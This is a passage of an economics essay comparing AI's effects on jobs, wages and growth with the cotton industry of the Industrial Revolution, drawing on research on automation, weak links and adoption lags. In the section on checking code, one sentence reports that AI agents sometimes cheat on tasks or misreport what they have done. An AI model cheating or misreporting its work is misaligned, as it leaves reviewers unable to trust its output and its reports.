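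After ChatGPT's release, the base pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference has since narrowed. Firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the younger group's average pay. Esposito and Zhang cite Revelio data in which the number of people in AI-related roles rose by 19 percent between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3 percent for all other roles.

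### Translators and illustrators

Translators are often paid by the word, as weavers were paid by the piece. An agency can translate a text by machine and pay a translator a lower rate to correct it, a job called post-editing.

Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, for $250. The agency then switches to paying 5 cents a word for correcting machine translations, and the translator gets through 4,000 words a day. Output rises by 60 percent, but daily pay falls to $200. The translator would have to correct 5,000 words a day to earn as much as before. This loss would not show up in employment figures, because the number of translators hasn't changed.

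Payroll records also leave out freelancers, so the best-documented studies provide little evidence about them. The Society of Authors, a British union, surveyed its members in early 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36 percent said they had lost work to generative AI and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Among illustrators the figures were 26 and 37 percent. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply. The survey also did not measure rates, so it can't show whether rates per word have fallen the way weavers' piece rates did.

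A report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which Esposito and Zhang summarise, is more positive. Clients on Upwork still pay people for tasks that AI could do. Projects involving AI have bigger budgets than similar projects without it because they take more hours, but freelancers don't earn more per hour. Both companies would benefit if this were true across the market.

### Why job losses may show up before new jobs

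An established company can use AI to answer customers' questions almost as soon as it buys the software. Someone who uses AI to start a company still has to finish a product and find buyers before hiring anyone. Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll statistics will therefore record the jobs AI removes years before the jobs it creates.

Esposito and Zhang look for a precedent in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of almost a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 percent of all payroll jobs. But new firms could create many jobs even without a new technology, so Esposito and Zhang also compare industries. Where computers and other machines could automate more of the work, older firms had clearly lost more jobs by 1982. New firms in those industries then seemed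 to gain more jobs, but by 1998 the margin of error was larger than the estimated gain.

In their model, a sudden 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, and hours would recover after about three years. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace, hours never fall more than 0.23 percent below normal and recover after nearly seven years.

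Official job figures for 72 American industries, up to early 2026, show no clear link between exposure to AI and either jobs lost at existing workplaces or jobs gained at new ones. The slow version of the model predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if AI had no effect on payrolls, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. They expect an effect to appear first in the hiring of beginners for exposed jobs, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one. Other researchers they cite estimate that people have started 10 to 20 percent more firms in industries where AI is most useful to founders, but some of that evidence suggests the new firms are smaller.

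Hiring by new firms is a better test than a small dip in total employment, which won't settle the question. In the computing era, the firms founded in a given year together still had about 80 percent of their original payroll after five years. If firms founded since 2022 in industries exposed to AI stay tiny or shrink much faster than that, the new jobs are not coming. A fall of several percent in total paid hours would also count against the slow version, because it would mean that AI was removing work faster than new firms could add it.

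Paid hours below normal would not alone refute the model. In one version, where people choose to work less as they get richer, paid hours are still about half a percent below normal after fifteen years.

The argument also needs a deadline, or people could use it to excuse bad job figures indefinitely. If the seven-year spread began with ChatGPT's release, employment should recover by about late 2029. Esposito and Zhang calculate that delays in recording new work could push the apparent recovery to between 2030 and 2034. A graduate who is 23 and looking for a first job in 2026 would be 27 to 31 by then.

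## What became scarce instead

When a product becomes cheap, new work tends to appear in supplying whatever is scarce as a result. Handloom weavers had two good decades because machines could spin cotton but could not yet weave it. The same machines left the mills short of raw cotton, because a pound of yarn takes at least a pound of cotton, however fast it is spun.

### Raw cotton

In Harley's figures for printing cloth, raw cotton accounted for 27 percent of the price of the yarn in the early 1780s, 59 percent in the late 1790s and 71 percent in 1811–15. The share rose before 1800 because the cost of spinning fell by almost three-quarters while the real price of raw cotton hardly changed. A mill owner who wanted cheaper yarn now had more to gain from cheaper raw cotton than from a better machine.

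Planters in the American South had the land to grow cotton, but the kind that thrived inland has seeds that cling to the fibre. One person could clean about a pound a day by hand, according to Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds, and American output rose from about 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Bale counts in Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* imply only about half as many pounds around both dates, but they also show roughly hundredfold growth.

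Planters forced enslaved people to plant, hoe and pick cotton. The gin did none of this work, and no machine picked cotton on a large scale until the 1940s. In 1850, 1.8 million of the 3.2 million enslaved people in the South were producing cotton, according to UCF's *Cotton is King*. Owners and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to new cotton land, often splitting up families. The government had taken much of that land from Native nations. Overseers set picking quotas and whipped people who fell short. Many pickers were hungry and short of sleep.

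Enslaved cotton workers' output per person rose by 400 percent between 1800 and 1860, according to the museum, which attributes the increase to higher quotas and the whip. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute most of it to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Both explanations can be partly true, and the system was brutal either way.

As cotton spread, the average price of an enslaved person rose from $600 to $1,800, according to UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)*. Free workers can hold out for more pay when their labour becomes scarce, as the weavers did in the 1790s, but enslaved people could not, so their owners took the whole increase.

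### Did slavery pay for the factories?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams claimed that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry, and historians have argued about this since. Sceptics such as Stanley Engerman answered that the profits of the slave trade were too small a part of British income to have mattered much.

The most detailed recent evidence supports Williams. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth used records of the compensation Parliament paid slaveholders after abolition to find where in Britain they lived. Areas with more slavery wealth had more cotton mills and fewer farm workers. Rich industrial areas might have bought more plantations, so the researchers also used the weather to isolate the effect of slavery wealth. When storms lengthened an Atlantic crossing, more captives died, and the traders' home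 areas ended up with less slavery wealth for reasons unrelated to local industry.

They estimate that slavery wealth raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of growth, and raised local income by more than 40 percent in the places most involved. Growth was slow at the time, so a decade of it added much less than it would now. The local pattern is the stronger finding, because the national total also depends on a model of how people and capital moved between places.

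That study concerns wealth from overseas slaveholding before 1835, so it doesn't settle how much the mills depended on American cotton grown by enslaved people. By about 1880 the South grew more cotton without slavery than it had in 1860, which suggests that growing cotton did not require slavery. But many of the growers were sharecroppers with little choice about what they planted, and nobody knows whether free farmers would have cleared the land as quickly after 1800. Slavery clearly made cotton cheaper sooner, but it is much harder to show whether British industry would have stalled without it.

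### Why haircuts become expensive

Cotton planters could eventually produce more fibre, but some things stay scarce because they consist mostly of a person's time. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with slow productivity growth, including many services, take up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

Suppose a weaver makes one yard of cloth an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn $10 an hour. A yard and a haircut each cost $10. Better looms raise the weaver's output to ten yards an hour, and wages rise to $50 everywhere, since a barber still earning $10 would leave to work at the mill. A yard now costs $5 and a haircut costs $50, although the barber still gives one an hour.

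A household that bought ten yards of cloth and ten haircuts used to spend $200, half of it on haircuts. If it now buys twenty yards and ten haircuts, it spends $600, including $500 on haircuts. The household is better off despite this "cost disease", because its pay has risen fivefold and its bill only threefold. Haircuts take a larger share of its spending because cloth has become so cheap.

The same arithmetic works inside a single job. If a job needs 50 hours of each of two tasks and a machine does the first task ten times faster, the job takes 55 hours instead of 100. If the machine is a thousand times faster, the job takes just over 50. Even if the first task becomes instant, the second still takes 50 hours, so output per hour can at most double. In general, if a share s of the hours disappears, output per hour rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), which is 2 when s is a half and 10 when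 s is nine-tenths.

This assumes the worker spends the freed hours on the other task. A worker who can't do the other task produces no more than before.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to automation in general. In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually people do almost none of the tasks they began with, yet growth is steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. This happens because automated goods become so cheap that their share of spending stops rising, and the few remaining human tasks become expensive.

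Economists call such tasks *weak links*, because total output depends on the scarcest of them. A single number, the elasticity of substitution σ, describes how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At zero, people need every task in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, unlimited output from one task would be enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 and ask what would happen if AI did some of today's work at no cost. If that work makes up a share s of GDP, then GDP is multiplied by

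(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Work that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid labour (33% of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

The small numbers in the first column depend on two assumptions. The first is the value of σ, which economists can't measure directly for tasks that AI hasn't yet taken over. The second is that the output of every other task stays the same, which means that the people whose work AI has taken over do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the second row at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19, and more of it would come from people retraining and relocating than from AI itself.

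History gives some support to the low numbers. Charles Jones points out, in a paper summarised by Conversable Economist (2026), that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87 percent of American productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

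To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grows at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. When they halve the rate of automation ChatGPT gave, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

In their forecasts, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at their past rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need a person, income in that version becomes infinite before 2060, and the model no longer describes a real economy.

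Even a small share of tasks left to people limits growth in the long run. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold and then grows only as fast as people get better at their 5 percent.

### Will the remaining tasks last?

The replies mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute how long people will be the weak link. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, σ hardly matters once the scarce tasks no longer need people, though energy and similar limits would remain. The post infers much of this from AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks. The history of cloth is a reason for caution, since machines had been spinning for about 250 years before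 a robot sewed a T-shirt. But none of those earlier machines could learn a new task, and the post's argument relies on that difference.

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks, when in practice inventors have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is the bottleneck. The history of cotton partly supports this. The gin arrived about a decade after yarn became cheap, but the power loom and the sewing machine took longer. Coey also suggests counting AI agents as extra workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population.

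*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the model, growth goes to infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

Weak links could also slow AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed number of chips and researchers. If AI can do more of the research tasks but runs no more efficiently, the same chips have to cover more work. If it runs more efficiently but can't do some of the tasks, human researchers limit the pace. Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough, which happens in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency is usually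 the slower of the two.

Tadepalli leaves out the chips that labs need for experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on chips mixed, because nobody outside the labs knows whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. Training runs can also take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers a lab has.

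*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that, even with unlimited computing, people would always be needed for work if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price. Nobody has yet shown that such a task exists, and for the next few decades the speed of automation matters more than whether every task is eventually automated.

### Chips, memory and power

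Rents for AI chips can rise while token prices fall, as happened in 2026, because the rent depends on how much a chip can earn in an hour. If a chip produces 2 million tokens an hour at $1 per million, it earns $2. If better software raises its output to 10 million tokens an hour and the price falls to 40 cents per million, it earns $4, and its owner can charge more rent.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of chips with "trying to buy drugs". The research firm helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has some financial interest in the shortage, but it also surveys both sides of the market for its price indexes. Phillips expects the cost of providing AI to rise further because of higher borrowing costs and political opposition to new data centres, which featured in November's American elections.

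AI data centres have also bought so many memory chips that phone makers pay more for theirs and phones have become more expensive. People who never use AI are therefore paying for part of the shortage. Electricity could become scarce next. If the cost of AI falls to near the cost of electricity, as Altman expects, then AI will become more expensive whenever power does.

The cotton trade suggests that shortages of this kind end. Raw cotton's share of the price of yarn fell from 71 percent to 54 percent by the late 1820s, because high demand had brought new land and forced labour into production. Companies can also build more chip factories and power plants, though both take years, but they can't increase the number of hours in an expert's day.

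### Checking the work

Much of the human work left in software is checking. The blog post *Refuting the “weak link” hypothesis* points out that people still have to review AI-written code for security holes, leaks of private data and wasted computing resources. It objects to calling this work a weak link because the work is necessary and responsible. The work is both, but the term describes only where the time goes.

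Suppose a programmer spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 reviewing it. If AI writes all the code and each piece takes as long to review as before, the programmer can review for all 40 hours and finish four times as much. If the code takes twice as long to review because it is unfamiliar, the programmer can finish only twice as much. AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, as Chan and colleagues note, so a reviewer can't just skim the code.

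People may lose even some of the steps they do better than AI. A person who takes over one step in the middle of a long job has to read what the AI has done and explain their own result to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that it can be cheaper to let AI do the whole sequence, including the step it does worse than a person. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

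Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. Nearly every link has to improve before the whole chain does, but someone who uses AI to break into a virology lab or bank network needs only one link to fail.

### Will human-made things gain value?

Some people expect buyers to pay more for human writing, art and company as the AI versions become cheap, much as a few still pay extra for handwoven cloth. Prices probably will rise, at least compared with AI output, but the makers won't necessarily be well paid. Sewing a shirt by hand takes about 12.5 hours, so the sewing alone costs $250 even if the sewer earns only $20 an hour. Makers earn a premium only if buyers will pay more than the makers could earn by spending that time on other work.

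Harris Tweed is probably Britain's best-known surviving handwoven cloth. By law, cloth can carry the name only if islanders in the Outer Hebrides weave it at home on looms they power themselves. But machines spin the yarn, and the trade supports a few hundred weavers at most, compared with about 240,000 handloom weavers in Britain in 1820.

Demand for human work could be much larger when the person is part of what people are buying, as with a nurse, a priest or a live musician. Empiricrafting, an economics newsletter, suggests that if people keep preferring humans for such work, real wages could rise even while workers' share of total income collapses. One of its two hosts sees a 71 percent chance that real wages rise within a century of human-level AI, while the other has no firm view.

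Sellers also need a way to prove that a person did the work. Readers used to treat a clumsy email as a sign of fraud and a fluent essay as a sign of effort, and Kirgis argues that AI has made both signs much less useful. An inspector can visit a weaver's shed and stamp the cloth, but the "Human Authored" mark for books, introduced in 2025 by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, relies largely on the author's word.

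## How long the gains from new technologies took to arrive

Some bottlenecks in the cotton trade lasted for decades. Yarn was already getting cheap in the 1790s, but handlooms still wove 90 percent of British cotton cloth in 1820. Once a machine is widely used, it can take decades more to make a whole country noticeably richer. Forecasters have often misjudged both delays, and they now disagree about whether AI will transform the economy within a few years or over several decades.

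### Power looms and spinning mills

Power looms did not weave half of Britain's cotton cloth until the early 1830s, nearly fifty years after Cartwright built his first one and about thirty after Horrocks's commercially successful design. Their number had grown about fortyfold in the previous twenty years.

According to an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook, the number of power looms around Manchester grew from about 2,000 in 14 factories in 1818 to 5,732 in 32 factories in 1821, or 42 percent a year. The same account put the total for Great Britain in 1823 at no less than 10,000, but the usual figure for 1820 is already 14,150, so the national counts are rough.

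The early power looms were slow, and once hand weavers' pay had collapsed, manufacturers probably had less reason to pay for a factory.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates that a new technology took an average of 42 years to reach a country after its invention. Non-Western countries then used it about half as intensively as Western ones. The average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the delay in the leading economies.

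Owners who did buy machines often used them badly. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies French cotton mills that adopted British spinning machines. French firms sold the machines, and people across the country knew how they worked. But spinners had always worked at home, so nobody knew how to lay out a spinning factory or manage hundreds of workers in one.

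According to records of individual plants from around 1800 and the 1840s, productivity in the cotton mills rose by 82 percent between 1806 and 1840, even though all of these mills had machines from the start. The early mills varied greatly in how much they produced with the same resources. By 1840 the worst had closed and better-run new mills had replaced them.

Ironworks and paper mills had been operating as large plants for centuries. Their productivity rose by 68 and 33 percent respectively over roughly the same period, but the good and bad plants improved together. The ironworks gained nearly as much as cotton without needing to reorganise, so the need to reorganise explains how cotton's gains came about better than it explains their size.

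The buildings also suggest that owners were experimenting. Early cotton mills varied almost at random in how many floors they had and how square they were, while later ones had similar designs. Mills that opened later were more productive than those with more experience, even after accounting for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the experienced mills should have done better.

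### Why cotton barely changed British growth at first

A fast-improving industry adds little to a country's growth while it is small. *Growth accounting* is a method of dividing a country's growth among its causes, and in its simplest form

contribution = share of the economy × productivity growth

By the usual estimates, cotton made up about 1 percent of British GDP in the early 1780s and 7 to 8 percent by 1811–13. By Harley's estimate, the real price of printing cloth fell by about 3.6 percent a year between the 1780s and the late 1820s. Some of that fall came from cheaper raw cotton, so 3 percent a year is a reasonable guess for productivity growth.

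When cotton was 1 percent of GDP, a 3 percent annual improvement in the mills added 0.03 percentage points to annual growth. At that rate, cotton would take more than thirty years to make the country 1 percent richer. When cotton was 7.5 percent of GDP, the same improvement added about 0.23 points, enough to make the country 1 percent richer every four or five years. All the famous spinning machines existed by 1779, but the cotton industry was then still too small for its progress to show in national figures.

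This calculation is a little low because it weights cotton by its share of national income. The proper weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP, which was larger. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) uses sales for 1830–60, when cotton's sales were about 10 percent of GDP and its productivity grew by around 2 percent a year, which gives 0.2 percentage points a year.

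### Steam

A technology that many industries use adds to growth because workers have more equipment and the equipment becomes cheaper to run. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates both effects for Britain.

Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 3.9 percent a year, and the owners of the engines received about 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two shows that extra engines added 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. Meanwhile, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0, after inflation. British industry was using about 9.7 million horsepower by 1910, so the cheaper power saved almost £38 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that saving added another 0.05 points a year. Railways added 0.07, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.21 points a year.

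The table sets Crafts's results for steam beside his figures for electricity and computing, which he calculated in much the same way.

| Technology | Period | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
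| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 only | 0.98 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam raised British output per worker by only about 1 percent in total from 1760 to 1830, and by about a fifth from 1830 to 1910. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. A steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. Higher-pressure engines burned much less coal, but they needed stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s.

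Railways provided about two-thirds of steam's contribution in 1850–70, when that contribution peaked. They hardly existed when Watt patented his engine, and Britain didn't open its first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, until 1830.

These figures measure what steam contributed, but they do not account for what else people would have done with the money they spent on engines. They also leave out most of the indirect gains, such as those from larger factories and cheaper shipping. Crafts thinks such gains were probably more important after 1850, which would make steam's total effect larger but even later.

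### Electric motors

American power companies opened their first commercial stations in the 1880s, but factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, which Rinehart (2026) summarised for the US Senate's banking committee. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the belts, so the work changed little.

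The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft, and could stop one without stopping the others. They could also build lighter, cheaper factories. But these changes made most sense in a new factory, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked.

Manufacturing productivity in the United States grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Gavin Wright compared industries that adopted individual motors at different rates, and their results imply that the motors added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing's productivity growth. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so the motors added about 0.7 points (0.3 × 2.4) to national growth, which is most of the 0.98 in the table.

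### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business can lower its measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm of 100 people handles 100 orders a week and puts ten of them to work redesigning the business around a new technology. The other 90 handle 90 orders, so output per worker falls by 10 percent. The ten are developing a better way of working, which is valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output. Two years later all 100 are back on orders and handle 130 a week. Measured productivity has risen by 44 percent from its low point, although the real improvement is 30 percent.

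The dip and the rise look like a letter J on a chart, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the *productivity J-curve*. It is one explanation for a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow described in 1987, when he wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. On this view, the boom of the late 1990s came partly from reorganisation that firms had paid for earlier.

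People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, because the dip looks the same whether or not the reorganisation will succeed. Many early French mills went out of business before they reached the rising part of the curve.

Crafts doubts that there was much of a puzzle. By his figures, computing added more to growth in 1974–90 than steam ever did, and he thinks economists had expected too much too soon. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, and Crafts estimates that the adjustment raises computing's contribution by nearly 0.2 points. Without it, computing's contribution is still well above steam's and about equal to that of early electricity.

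### Three forecasts

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". About seventy years later, American households still pay for the electricity they use.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. They were nowhere near it in 1985, and more than sixty years after the forecast they still can't do all of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job.

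Krugman underestimated the internet in 1998, when he predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that it had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Smith (2026) replies in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that information technology was already driving a productivity boom when Krugman wrote. The boom faded in the mid-2000s, but by then the internet had changed how companies found customers and managed their suppliers.

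These three forecasts show that a forecaster can be right about what a technology will eventually do but wrong about the date by a working lifetime. They don't show how often forecasters fail, because people remember the forecasts that went badly wrong.

### How fast AI is spreading

Individuals have adopted AI far faster than mill owners adopted power looms. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers and the internet had each reached about 20 percent two or three years after they became widely available. Chatbots could spread quickly because they need no new buildings and run on phones or computers that most people already own.

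But those figures count anyone who has tried AI, while the loom figures give the share of cloth that looms wove. The comparable AI figure would be the share of all work it does, which is much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that adoption is growing quickly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

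Carollo and colleagues also find that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Deming was more positive in a Hoover Institution (2025) interview, arguing that the tools had already raised productivity.

AI could raise productivity by an amount that is hard to see in the statistics. Suppose people use AI in a tenth of all working hours and it saves them a fifth of that time. That frees 2 percent of all hours. If people use the freed hours as productively as the rest, output rises by about 2 percent, or half a percentage point a year if the gain is spread over four years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

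### Data centres and GDP

Spending on AI has affected the economy sooner than using it has. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the rise in data-centre investment. By the third quarter of 2026, that investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumes that companies import three-quarters of what they buy for data centres, mainly computers. Imports don't add to American GDP, so only the remaining quarter of the extra investment does.

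Rising share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, and including this effect brings the total to 0.6 percent. Furman warns that this is only one model. It covers only demand, meaning what people and companies spend, and leaves out any gain from AI making workers more productive. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects American investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which would be a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railway or electricity booms took. Over eight years it comes to about 29 percent of one year's GDP. Britain's railways were worth about 30 percent of GDP by 1855, after 25 years of building, and they then added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth for two decades. Railway lines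 last for decades, but AI chips go out of date within several years, so investors in data centres need their returns much sooner.

### Will AI's effects be slow?

AI researchers who expect slow effects stress how long people take to reorganise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change the economy profoundly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its economic effects. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but each one still has to go through clinical trials that take years. The researchers don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to know whether regulators could make drug testing faster without making it less safe.

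In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect adoption to take longest, possibly decades, where mistakes can kill people.

The French mills and American factories support this argument, since in both cases the machines arrived well before anyone used them properly. But managers can ask AI to help redesign their work, whereas a spinning mule could not help its owner design a better mill. They can also copy a successful method from another firm much faster than mill owners could in 1810. Neither advantage would speed up a clinical trial, in which patients have to take a drug for months before anyone knows whether it works.

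In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel argues that AI will have fast effects, based on its progress in mathematics over about three years. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then, by speeding up its own improvement, to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

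The history of mathematics is strong evidence about how fast AI can improve where a computer can check its answers, but much weaker evidence about how fast the economy will change. A correct proof is finished once someone has checked it, while a new drug or a new way of running a hospital still needs years of work.

Other forecasters disagree widely on dates. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, and gives 2040 as the midpoint of a forecast for when machines could do all work. Both predict much faster change than steam, electricity or computing brought.

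How long the gains from a new technology took to arrive depends on when the count begins. Crafts puts steam's main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine and electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The computing boom of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Continuing this series would give AI a delay of perhaps ten or fifteen years. But steam's delay is nearly 140 years if the count begins in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines, and computing's is also longer if it begins in the 1950s, when companies were already using computers. For AI, the count could begin with ChatGPT in 2022 or with the agents that companies started using widely in 2026.

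### What would settle the disagreement

AI's small effect on GDP so far doesn't help to decide which side is right, because both expected it. Patel thinks the effect is small because current AI is still worse than people at almost everything. Kapoor and colleagues attribute more of it to institutions, though they agree that AI has weaknesses and see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

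They plan to repeat those tests with newer models. If the reviewers begin to accept the papers, one of the main reasons to doubt Patel's dates will weaken. But good papers would still be little evidence of how quickly hospitals, banks or builders can change.

The best evidence on how long AI's gains will take to arrive will come from work that AI already does well but that people must approve or reorganise before anyone benefits. If AI produces many more promising drugs and the number of approved drugs hardly changes for a decade, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right about medicine. If regulators find ways to test the drugs much faster, the wait will have been shorter than we would expect from history.

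New firms could also shorten the wait for gains from AI. The French cotton industry improved mainly because better mills replaced bad ones, which took about 34 years. If companies built around AI take customers from older rivals within a few years, national productivity could rise even if the older firms never learn to reorganise.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests checking whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Four years after ChatGPT's release, most people in AI-exposed jobs still have them, which looks more like gradual change. But the test has no threshold, so people could argue about the result indefinitely.

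Growth figures will eventually help show whether AI is raising productivity, though how soon depends on the size of the effect. Suppose productivity growth typically strays about one point from its trend in any given year. The average over several years then typically strays by one point divided by the square root of the number of years. If AI adds one point to annual growth, the gain would be twice this typical error after four years. If it adds half a point, that would take sixteen years. Growth of 10 percent a year would be obvious within one year.

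## What changes if machines can do every task

If AI eventually learned to do everything people do, slow reorganisation would only postpone a harder problem. In June 1821, the year his chapter on machinery appeared, Ricardo wrote in a private letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor", a line Acemoglu and Johnson quote in their study of the weavers. Later generations of British workers found jobs on the railways and in offices, but AI that could do any task, with robots for the physical ones, might leave people no other trade to move to.

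### Wages before and after the last tasks

Economists often study automation with a model that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s. It treats production as a list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Automating a task has two opposing effects on pay, as it did for the weavers. Firms want more of the remaining human tasks done, which tends to raise pay, but more workers compete for those tasks, which tends to lower it.

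Korinek and Suh (2024) take the model to its limit in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task a person can. Suppose h is the share of tasks that still need a person and Y is output per worker. As long as people are scarcer than machines, the wage in their model is

w = (Y × h)^(1/σ)

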